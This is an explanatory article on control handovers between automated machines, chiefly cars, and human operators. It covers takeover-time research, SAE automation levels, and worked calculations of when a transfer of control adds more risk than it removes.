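# Handover delays between robots and human operators, and when transferring control raises risk

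## What happens when control passes between a robot and a person?

Many machines that move by themselves, such as cars, drones and exploration robots, still need a person for part of the job. Engineers call this arrangement shared autonomy, in which a person and an automated controller both steer one machine, either together or in turns. A transfer of control, or handover, happens when authority over the machine passes from the automation to the person, or the other way. (Roboticists also use "handover" for a robot arm giving someone a cup, which is a different subject.) A handover often takes several seconds, during which the machine keeps moving unless it was already standing still.

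Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, staged a typical handover in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the person in the driver's seat played a memory game, pressing a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. When the car was seven seconds away from a crash site in its lane, three beeps sounded and "Please Take Over!" appeared at the top left of the windscreen. The driver stopped playing, took control, moved left to pass the crash, moved back to the right and returned control to the automation. Each of the 57 participants went through nine such events, with varying traffic density and game difficulty, and none of them crashed.

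### From detection to competent control

A handover to a person has a machine stage, a human stage and then another machine stage. The automation first has to detect something it can't handle, such as a crash scene, missing lane markings or a failed radar. Detection can come well after the problem begins, and the standard intervals below don't include that delay. The software then has to decide to request help rather than brake or carry on, and send a takeover request, the signal for the person to take control.

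The person has to notice the signal, let go of whatever they were doing, look up, understand the scene, choose an action and move their hands and feet. Most of the difficulty is in understanding the scene. Human-factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which covers what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. A driver who has spent a minute on a game may see the wreck at once and still not know whether another car is coming up fast in the left lane. Some of this looking has to happen early to be useful. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) cites driving research in which people who had not scanned across a curve some five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. A driver who gets control three seconds before the curve gets it too late for that scan.

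The machine responds last. A car takes a moment to move sideways after the driver turns the wheel, and longer to slow substantially after the driver brakes.

Several intervals run through this sequence, and they're easy to confuse:

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Handover delay | the automation or the person decides on a transfer | the new controller's first competent action takes effect on the machine |
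| Takeover time | the takeover request goes out | the person makes a first deliberate control input |
| Time budget | the takeover request goes out | the machine reaches the hazard, or the automation reaches its limit |
| Takeover buffer | the person makes that first deliberate input | the time budget runs out |

The time budget is the takeover time plus the takeover buffer. In the Delft simulator it was seven seconds, or about 194 metres at 100 km/h. A driver who first steers deliberately after three seconds has already travelled 83 metres, leaving four seconds and 111 metres for the whole evasive manoeuvre. Because a driver can regain control of a car before it is out of danger, Liang and colleagues also recorded when the driver had finished changing lanes or had stopped slowing down.

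The handover delay is the interval that matters most for safety. It starts with the decision to transfer control, before any signal goes out, and ends when the machine does something useful. It starts earlier and ends later than the takeover time, which is much easier to log.

The time budget is also less fixed than it looks. It is based on the car holding its speed and lane after the request, which a well-designed car may not do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for automated driving, gives the example of a car whose radar fails. The automation issues a request, then keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, which increases the time available.

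Researchers also disagree somewhat about when takeover time ends. The international standard defines it as running from the request to "the start of manual driving", but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers read that phrase in two ways. Some stop the clock when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that activates manual driving. Others wait for the first conscious input, typically a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The review uses the later moment, partly because the time people take to get their hands back on the wheel hardly varies between situations. This is probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Timing the first touch therefore gives a short, steady figure that has little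 bearing on how soon the driver can act sensibly.

Even the stricter measure, which requires two degrees of steering, counts a panicked jerk as a takeover as readily as a considered swerve. In the simulator study, Liang and colleagues suspect that drivers who resumed control within three seconds had often reacted hastily. Their evidence is indirect (those drivers afterwards wished for a slightly longer buffer), but the suspicion is reasonable. It is a good reason to treat the speed of a takeover separately from its quality, as *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) does.

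### Levels of driving automation

A car needs more or less of this sequence depending on what its designers expect of the person inside. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, which include three arrangements relevant to handovers.

Under constant supervision (Level 2), the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in immediately when something goes wrong, with or without an alert. Under takeover on request (Level 3), the automation does all of the driving within set conditions, such as motorway traffic jams. The person may do other things but must stay able to respond. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can react to without monitoring it. With no driver needed (Levels 4 and 5), the automation also handles its own failures. Level 4 works only within set conditions, while Level 5 works wherever a typically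 skilled human could drive.

SAE defines these levels, but the manufacturer assigns one to each feature based on what it designed the feature to do. No test measures the level, so a buyer can learn from "Level 3" who is supposed to respond to a request to take over, but not whether that person will respond in time.

If nobody takes over in time, the machine carries out its own fallback manoeuvre, such as stopping, pulling over or, for a drone, hovering. SAE uses "fallback" more broadly to include the person's response, and at Level 3 the person normally provides the fallback. Level 3 automation must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover. If nobody responds, some Level 3 cars can pull onto a hard shoulder if there is a clear one, while others may stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights. SAE's definition requires the automation to be able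 to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, only from Level 4 upwards.

Few cars on sale offer takeover on request. TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance 'eyes-off' driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) reports that almost all assisted-driving systems on the market are Level 2, and that some executives consider passing control back and forth unworkable or unsafe. Mercedes-Benz, the only company to have introduced Level 3 in the United States, has halted its programme there. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series and forecasts that Mercedes will do the same in two of its models. The reasons given for these retreats are mostly high cost, weak demand and slow regulation, rather than problems with handovers. Other companies are still entering the market.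 Ford plans an eyes-off system from 2028, and Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

### Different ways of passing control

In the Delft example, control transfers all at once, but it can also be blended. A simple blending scheme gives the machine the command *u* = *αh* + (1 − *α*)*r*, where *h* is the person's input, *r* is the automation's, and *α* is the person's share of authority, between 0 and 1. When the person takes over all at once, *α* jumps from 0 to 1. In a gradual handover it rises over a second or two, and some systems always keep it between the two values. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein consider systems in which the person and the automation take turns.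 They set a demanding standard that control should pass quickly, safely and smoothly in both directions, and that whoever holds it should always be able to act competently.

It also matters who starts the handover. In the motorway example the automation did, and automation can plan a handover further ahead than a last-minute alarm allows. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, describe robots that explore terrain with regions too complex or risky for them. The robot plans when to ask for a supervisor's attention as well as when to hand over control. Since supervisors take time to respond, it makes sense to ask for their attention separately and earlier.

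A person can also start a transfer. In SAE's example, a Level 3 car's front tyre bursts, and the driver feels the car pull to one side and takes the wheel without waiting for a request. Without a request, takeover time has no starting point, and the driver does much of the noticing and understanding before deciding to take over. SAE expects Level 3 automation to hand over control when the person wants it, because the person may have felt a fault that no sensor monitors, such as a broken suspension part.

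A Level 4 car may deliberately take longer to hand over control in order to protect people. If a passenger asks to drive in the middle of a tight curve, the automation can release control gradually as the passenger's steering shows that they are fully engaged, effectively blending its control with theirs. If the car is travelling in a fast convoy with small gaps, it can leave the convoy before handing over control.

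Control can also pass from the person to the machine. Zilberstein mentions systems that detect an unintended drift out of lane or a likely collision at a junction and briefly take control. These transfers can be very quick because the sensors are already running.

Finally, the person may be a remote operator who controls or advises the machine over a communication link. SAE International distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, the person brakes and steers in real time, so control passes to them, and the link adds its own delay to the human one. In remote assistance, the automation keeps driving and receives only information or advice. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to drive on. Because the car has already stopped, a slow answer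 mainly prolongs the wait, though a car standing in a live lane is also a hazard.

### Why hand over at all?

Designers accept these complications because people and automation fail in different situations. According to Zilberstein, a person may perceive the situation better, be able to do things the machine can't (such as carrying a robot vacuum cleaner upstairs), or be more skilled at a particular action. His driving examples come from a 2012 talk by Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project. A car should ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but obey a policeman signalling traffic to stop, and the sensing systems of the time could not reliably handle such cases. The technology has advanced since then, but people and automation still have different strengths.

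Human drivers have weaknesses too. They drift out of their lane and overlook a pedestrian crossing that appears suddenly, and SAE suspects they may not be able to drive safely in a tightly packed convoy. A machine that always had the right controller in charge would perform better than either controller alone.

*When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a takeover as "not an instantaneous event", and an expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) regards control transitions as moments of elevated risk. For some machines the delay hardly matters. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode, keeps its battery charged and waits for engineers on Earth to work out a new plan. Zilberstein calls a system "strong" if it plans for human help and always stays in a safe state until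 the help comes, even when the person is slow or makes mistakes. A rover can come close to that by staying still, but a car travelling at 100 km/h can't stop immediately.

Some arithmetic on the Delft scene shows why. Suppose the automation can brake but can't steer around the wreck, which an alert driver could easily do. At the moment of the request, gentle, steady braking at about 2 m/s² would stop the car just short of the crash. If the car instead holds its speed while it waits for the driver, the braking it would need rises as *v* / [2(*T* − *t*)], where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *T* the seven-second time budget and *t* the seconds already spent waiting. The required braking is 3.5 m/s² after three seconds, 6.9 m/s² (an emergency stop) after five, and nearly 14 m/s² after six, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

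Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because of the traffic behind, so the driver's swerve may well be the best outcome available if it comes in time. But the automation has to choose between handing over and stopping before anyone knows whether this driver will be ready in two seconds or six, and each second spent waiting at full speed makes stopping a worse fallback. Transferring control may therefore be the worse choice even when the person is the better controller, and it is hard to tell in advance when this is the case.

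## When does a transfer add more risk than it removes?

The usual argument for a handover is that a person should take over when the automation is uncertain, because the person would do better. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) applies this argument to surgery. A stitching robot's software runs several learned models together to measure how uncertain their predictions are. High uncertainty suggests a situation unlike the training data, where mistakes are more likely, so the software passes control to the surgeon. According to *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a surgeon who had to decide when to step in would need to watch the robot constantly and guess what it will do next.

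The conclusion of this argument doesn't follow from its two premises without a third, that the person will reduce risk in the time remaining by more than the transfer adds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, turns this into a design requirement that the handover delay have an upper bound and that the robot have a safe way to wait if the delay is longer than the remaining safety margin.

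Researchers who train robots can often leave the third premise out because their robots can stop. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that "it is possible to pause task execution while waiting to transfer control". The physical robot in that study handled fabric, which doesn't become more dangerous while a supervisor walks across the room, so the delay only takes up the supervisor's time. A delay may be nearly as harmless for a suturing robot, at least while nothing is bleeding, but the same rule can do harm in a moving car.

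Uncertainty is also a poor measure of danger, since a scene can be new to the software and harmless. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for training robots with limited human help, therefore scores novelty and risk separately. However, *Physical AI* points out that this "risk" is the chance of failing at the task, not the chance of hurting someone.

### Steady danger

Two small calculations show how much delay a handover can have before it adds more risk than it removes. All the numbers are invented, so only how the results change with them matters.

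In the first case, a car has to get through *T* seconds of heavy spray on a busy motorway. Let *a* be the chance of an accident in each second while the automation drives, *h* the chance while an alert person drives, and *t* the chance during the transfer. These letters have new meanings from here on. Assume *t* is greater than *h*, because the person is still working out what is going on and may jerk the wheel.

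If the automation keeps control throughout, the expected number of accidents is *aT*. If it hands over with a delay of *d* seconds, the expected number is *td* + *h*(*T* − *d*). Handing over helps only if the second figure is smaller, which rearranges to

*d* < *T*(*a* − *h*) / (*t* − *h*).

Suppose that over a period of *T* = 20 seconds, the expected number of accidents per second is *a* = 0.002 under automation, *h* = 0.0005 under the person (a quarter of the automation's rate) and *t* = 0.006 during the transfer (three times the automation's rate). The transfer then reduces risk only if it takes less than about 5.5 seconds. A three-second delay cuts the expected accidents over the whole period from 0.040 to about 0.027, while an eight-second delay raises them to 0.054, even though the safer driver ends up in control.

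The longest acceptable handover delay increases with the duration of the danger. It would be only 2.7 seconds for ten seconds of spray and 16 seconds for a minute of spray. A short difficult patch is therefore a weak reason to hand over control.

The acceptable delay depends more on who controls the machine during the transfer than on how well the person drives afterward. A driver who never crashed (*h* = 0) would extend the limit only from 5.5 seconds to 6.7, while halving the risk during the transfer, to 0.003, would extend it to 12. If the automation could keep driving as well as before until the person was ready, *t* would fall to *a*, and any delay shorter than the danger itself would be acceptable.

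### A deadline

The wreck in the Delft simulator is a different kind of problem, because the person has to act before the seven seconds run out.

Suppose the automation would fail to avoid the hazard 10% of the time. A person who takes over fails 2% of the time if they act in time and 80% of the time if they act too late. If a share *q* of people act too late, handing over fails with probability 0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.80*q*. That is below 0.10 only if *q* is below 0.08/0.78, or about 10.3%. Handing over therefore reduces the risk only if roughly nine in ten people act in time, even though those who do fail one-fifth as often as the automation.

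Whether people take over in time depends on how their delays are distributed. Response delays can't be negative but can be very long, so researchers often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. This example assumes a median of three seconds and a log-standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two thirds of people between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds. These values are illustrative, not measured from real drivers. The example also assumes that the automation sends the request as soon as it decides to, and that anyone whose handover delay is shorter than the time budget is in time, with no buffer for the manoeuvre.

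| Handover delays | Mean delay | Time budget | Share late | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 3 s, log-standard deviation 0.5 | 3.4 s | 5 s | 15% | 14% |
| Median 3 s, log-standard deviation 0.5 | 3.4 s | 7 s | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Median 3.3 s, log-standard deviation 0.25 | 3.4 s | 5 s | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Median 4 s, log-standard deviation 0.1 | 4.0 s | 5 s | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The automation alone fails 10% of the time. Transferring control to the first group with a five-second budget raises the failure rate to 14%, even though the group's mean delay is only 3.4 seconds. With a seven-second budget, the rate falls to 5.5%. A transfer is as risky as leaving the automation in control when the budget is about 5.7 seconds.

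In the last two rows, the budget is still five seconds and only the people differ. A group with the same mean delay but less spread fails less than half as often as the first group. The last group is slower on average but the safest, because hardly anyone in it is very slow. When there is a deadline, the safety of a handover depends on the slow tail of the delay distribution, and the mean delay is a poor guide to that tail.

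The 80% failure rate for late takeovers matters as much as the delays. If the car braked while it waited, so that late takeovers failed only 30% of the time, the break-even share of late drivers would rise from 10% to 29%. With a five-second budget, the first group would then fail 6.3% of the time, which is still less often than the automation.

Both calculations are special cases of a formula from Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, who studied when software should pass a decision to its user. They give the expected value of asking a person as

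∫ *P*(*τ*) [*Q*(*τ*) − *W*(*τ*)] d*τ*,

where *P*(*τ*) is the probability density of an answer arriving after time *τ*, *Q* is the quality of the person's decision, and *W* is the cost of having waited that long. In steady danger *W* rises in a straight line, so only the mean delay counts (as long as few delays outlast the danger). With a deadline *W* is flat and then jumps, so only the share of late answers counts. Many road situations probably lie somewhere between. A cost that curves upwards, as the braking needed to stop short of the wreck does, gives slow people more weight than the mean does.

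Scerri and colleagues learned the importance of *W* from Friday, a program that rescheduled meetings for a research group. Friday had learned when to ask its user before acting, but once it asked, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the program made the decision itself. One of these time-outs then led it to wrongly cancel the group's weekly research meeting. The stakes were low, but the same problem arises in a car. When the wait runs out, the decision returns to the automation that was unfit to make it in the first place, with less time left to make it.

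### Why requests come at bad moments

Real handovers are a biased sample of driving because the automation triggers them when conditions are difficult. Figures for ordinary drivers on ordinary roads may therefore not suit these formulas.

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and similar processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, including stepping in when the automation can't cope. By then something is probably already wrong, and the process may need unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

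Automation tends to weaken the skills an operator needs to take over, because manual skills fade without use, particularly the fine judgement of how hard and how soon to act. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching screens may now perform like an inexperienced one. They can make a process swing back and forth around its target, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Their knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often.

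Operators also need time to build up situation awareness. In the plants Bainbridge described, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this. An operator who has to act quickly does so on minimum information. Operators can't stay alert all day either, because vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

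In the deadline example, all this makes more people late and raises the failure rate of those who act in time. Suppose that in the difficult situations that trigger requests, the median delay is four seconds instead of three, and people who act in time fail 5% of the time instead of 2%. With a seven-second budget, a designer who had measured drivers in easy conditions would expect a failure rate of 5.5%. The actual rate would be about 15%, so the automation, which fails 10% of the time, should have kept control.

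Later accidents follow Bainbridge's description closely. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that borrows her title, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had given the navigation system the wrong sea state and then widened its steering limits. They handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The ship began turning more and more sharply, for no reason he could see, so he switched off the automation and steered by hand, as training recommends. His corrections made the turns worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees and 298 people were injured before the captain and staff captain ran back and steadied it. The mate could presumably steer a ship, but he didn't know the settings and had no time to find out.

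Better automation may make this worse. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, describes an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Drivers who don't realise they have lost track of the traffic have no reason to refuse a handover. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) warns that remote operators of autonomous ships may also misunderstand the automation's limits and miss the narrow window for retaking control.

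This evidence explains how handovers fail better than it shows how often they do, because investigators write reports about takeovers that ended badly and not about those in which the pilot landed normally. Endsley cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. That is a small number for four decades of flying, although airline pilots train and take tests far more often than motorists do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the whole field's habit of treating the variability of human performance purely as a liability. It argues that few of the usual remedies would work at all without that variability. The objection is fair and fits the figures above, since the reason for handing over is that a person can improvise. But improvising usually takes time, so when there is a deadline, some of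 the variability means that people respond late.

The timing of the request adds to the problem, because software often detects danger late. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) tested transfers in the other direction, with an automated copilot taking over from a human driver when a risk score passed a threshold. The system failed in 7% of simulated runs, mostly on tracks with abrupt, tight bends, where the score passed the threshold when it was too late for the copilot to recover the car. A human taking over instead of the copilot would have needed the alarm several seconds earlier.

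### Needless requests and repeated switching

Lowering the threshold so that the automation requests a handover sooner gives the person more time, but it also produces more requests in situations the automation would have handled well, and those requests carry their own risk.

In the earlier example of 20 seconds of spray and a three-second delay, handing over prevents 0.0135 expected accidents when the danger is real. If the request is a mistake and the automation is actually as safe as the person, at 0.0005 expected accidents per second, handing over adds 0.0165. Because a needless handover adds slightly more risk than a justified one removes, more than 55% of requests must be justified for the arrangement to reduce risk overall.

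When danger is rare, even an accurate detector can make mostly unnecessary takeover requests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangerous stretches and wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones. If one stretch in a hundred is dangerous, about a third of its requests are justified. On these numbers, the detector would make the car less safe, even though it would look excellent in a test. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a general method for comparing a person with automation, weighing each one's misses and false alarms by how serious they are and by how common failures are. A takeover that comes too late to help can be counted as a miss.

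Needless requests may also change how people respond to later ones. Strauch notes that operators who hear frequent false alarms sometimes silence them, and that investigators traced a 1987 train crash that killed 16 people to this kind of action. Drivers would probably also respond more slowly to takeover requests, or stop believing them, after enough needless ones. Direct measurements of this effect for takeover requests are hard to find, though, so its size is largely a guess.

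Robot researchers have tried several ways to limit requests for help. *ThriftyDAgger* gives the robot a budget of interventions and sets its thresholds to stay within it. *REALM* (2025) used a comparison system that asked for help when the robot's possible actions varied too much. The researchers tuned that system by trial and error so that the operator could help when the robot needed it, with as few mistaken requests as possible. These methods limit requests because the supervisor's attention is scarce. Moving machines also need to limit requests, but for a different reason.

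Frequent switching back and forth adds time. Hoque and colleagues compare a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each with one who takes over twice for ten actions each, so both perform 20 actions. Each takeover requires two switches, one to the human and one back. If a switch takes *L* units of time and an action takes one, the first supervisor needs 20*L* + 20 units and the second needs 4*L* + 20. With *L* = 5, that is 120 units against 40.

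An earlier method, SafeDAgger, switched often because it used a single threshold. It gave the supervisor control when the predicted difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's rose above that threshold, and returned control as soon as the difference fell below it. LazyDAgger reduces switching by using a second, stricter threshold for returning control, so the robot resumes only when its proposed action is much closer to the supervisor's actual one. This cut switches by an average of 60% in simulation and by 60% in the fabric experiments, where the robot also succeeded 60% more often than with SafeDAgger.

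Those robots could pause, but in the motorway example every switch adds time at the most dangerous of the three rates, and the 5.5-second limit applies to the total transfer time in the 20 seconds. Two takeovers, with control returned after each, make four transfers. If each took 1.5 seconds, they would take six seconds in total, which would be riskier than never handing over, even if the person drove for all the remaining time.

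### When the automation is failing outright

But when the automation is about to stop working altogether, almost any handover is better than none.

The formulas also imply that a slow, confused driver is still better than nobody. If the automation would fail 70% of the time instead of 10%, the break-even share of late drivers rises to 87%. With the delays in the first row of the table, even a budget of 1.7 seconds would justify handing over. In steady danger, once *a* is as large as *t*, the longest acceptable delay is the whole period.

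Sudden failures are also the ones people handle worst. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane. The other 25% could, which supports the objection, but that success rate is too low to rely on.

Waiting too long to take over can be as dangerous as taking over too readily. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by correcting harder and harder until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive and came within seconds of hitting the sea before the pilots recovered. Investigators suggested that the accident would probably not have happened if the captain had taken manual control as soon as the engine lost power. In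 the terms of the deadline example, the pilots would have had a generous time budget at that point, but it ran out while the autopilot was compensating. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault in this way until it is out of control. She advised that automation should monitor for unusual corrections and fail obviously.

So the objection holds when the automation can no longer do anything useful. That is a narrow condition, because a system that can't do its whole job can often still do something. If the car in the simulator can't steer around the wreck, carrying on as before might fail 70% of the time and an emergency stop only 10%. The handover should then be compared with the stop, which brings the break-even share of late drivers back to 10.3%.

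Bainbridge sorted failures by how quickly they develop. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Somewhat faster failures may leave room for a few heavily practised manual responses that gain time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

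## How long do drivers need to resume control safely?

In most experiments, drivers make their first deliberate input within three seconds of the warning, on average. They need more time to get the car out of danger, and some take far longer than average to do either. Researchers most often publish the average time to the first input, but it is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow.

### Time to the first input

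The largest pool of measurements comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Each study tested one or more conditions, such as reading in light traffic, yielding 520 average takeover times in all. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

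Most of the average takeover times are near the low end of the range. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Of the 520 averages, 368 were three seconds or less and 34 were above five. In the slowest condition, participants had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Apart from that study, no average was above 8.7 seconds. Near the other extreme, participants who only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

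Each of the 520 figures describes a group of drivers, not an individual. Later papers are sometimes unclear about this. The review by Liang and colleagues, for example, calls them "520 takeover cases". Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because collisions depend on the slowest drivers, not the average.

Later work has changed researchers' questions more than their numbers. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 of the 277 records they found in two databases, covering English-language work published between 2010 and 2025. They considered takeover time, time budget and outcome together rather than calculating a new average, since a three-second takeover may be fine with ten seconds available and disastrous with four. They also excluded studies that stopped timing before the driver's first conscious input. Zhang and colleagues had counted a button press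 as a takeover, so the two reviews don't measure quite the same thing.

### The slow tail

A few slow drivers pull up the average takeover time. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher. Most studies publish only a mean and a standard deviation, so readers can only guess how long the slowest drivers took.

If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, as the earlier deadline example assumed, their spread can still be roughly estimated. A mean 12% above the median implies a log-standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the first row of that example's table. The standard deviations that Liang and colleagues list for 28 conditions from three experiments imply values between about 0.26 and 0.56. The safest group in the table, at 0.1, was therefore much more uniform than any group of drivers in those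 experiments.

When drivers are in no hurry, some take a very long time to resume control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish whole distributions, and Zhang and colleagues asked for the time of every takeover. Groups with longer mean takeover times also tend to vary more (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82), so a mean gives some indication of how long the slowest takeovers last. However, some participants in these experiments never responded, and the published means leave them out, so the means can't show how often this happened.

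### What lengthens the delay

Zhang and colleagues studied what slows drivers down by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so that ideally the two conditions differed in only one factor.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
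| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies each.

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time, and this effect reflects how quickly drivers choose to respond more than how quickly they can. Across all 520 averages, the mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time alone therefore doesn't show whether the driver was slow or had no reason to rush.

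Holding a phone or tablet slows a driver's return to the controls. According to Zhang and colleagues, moving the arms from the device to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the signal, especially when the arms have far to go. Purely mental or auditory tasks made no clear difference to the average takeover time. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, a phone conversation changed the mean takeover time by less than 0.4 seconds in every condition. These results cover only speed, and a driver can grab the wheel promptly while still thinking about the call.

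The form of a warning matters mainly when the warning is easy to miss. A driver reading a screen can overlook a dashboard light, but will usually notice a beep or a vibrating seat. Once a warning includes sound or vibration, further refinements help little. For example, signals that indicate where the hazard is didn't shorten the mean takeover time, although they might help the driver choose the right manoeuvre.

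Drivers take longer to resume control in heavy traffic because they have more to look at. In Körber's study, younger drivers with seven seconds to respond and no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic (at most ten vehicles per kilometre of lane) and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic (at least twenty).

Age has little effect on takeover time. Körber's older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds in the same two conditions, slightly less than the younger ones. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) put the average difference between age groups at 0.10 seconds. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may make up for it by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks. Li and colleagues, however, found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, against 3.61 for younger ones. In the reanalysis by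 Ayoub and colleagues, predicted takeover time rose with age up to 45 and then fell, but the fall may not be real because they used each group's average age and most participants were under 45.

The effect of fatigue is harder to assess. In their review, Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, an urge to sleep, from the broader exhaustion that follows hard mental work or long, monotonous monitoring, which a driver can feel without being sleepy. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their analysis because too few studies had recorded it, though they expected it to affect takeover time. The clearest result comes from an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues describe in their simulator study. Tired drivers given five seconds to take control did so less well than alert drivers, braking harder, choosing worse paths and running a higher risk of crashing.

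Several of these factors can occur at once. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the expected time. It predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds for an urgent situation with an audible warning, a visual task, free hands and no other traffic to consider. If the driver is holding a device and has to consider other vehicles, the predicted mean rises to about 3.25 seconds.

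### From first input to safe control

A driver who has turned the wheel by two degrees may still crash, so researchers also measure what follows. They record how hard the driver brakes and steers, how far the car strays from its lane, and the lowest time to collision, which is the time until impact if both vehicles kept their present speeds. In their review, Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators but no agreed standard for combining them.

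Indicators of takeover quality can conflict. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Others object that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant and, in dense traffic, may endanger the car behind. A fast response is also an unreliable sign of quality. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers under heavy mental load or time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

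The Delft experiment shows why the quality of a takeover needs its own measurements. Liang and colleagues found that denser traffic led to harder braking, larger steering angles, smaller margins and more worry about an accident, although nobody crashed. A count of crashes alone would have suggested that the seven-second budget was adequate in every condition. A harder memory game reduced the minimum time to collision without significantly changing how hard people braked or steered, so measuring only braking and steering would have missed its effect.

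Researchers know less about how long the manoeuvre takes than about how long drivers take to begin it. In the Delft study by Liang and colleagues, drivers who finished changing lanes or slowing down within a second of their first conscious input performed poorly, probably because they rushed. The researchers infer that a car should give drivers at least one second after the takeover, which is a bare minimum for a single lane change.

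Another experiment points to a larger figure, four seconds. Li and colleagues, studying the fatigue that comes from having too little to do, tested takeover buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. The Delft researchers report in their review that four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate, but in their simulator paper they report that drivers completed every takeover and liked the four-second buffer best. Four seconds would be a safety requirement only if the first account is correct.

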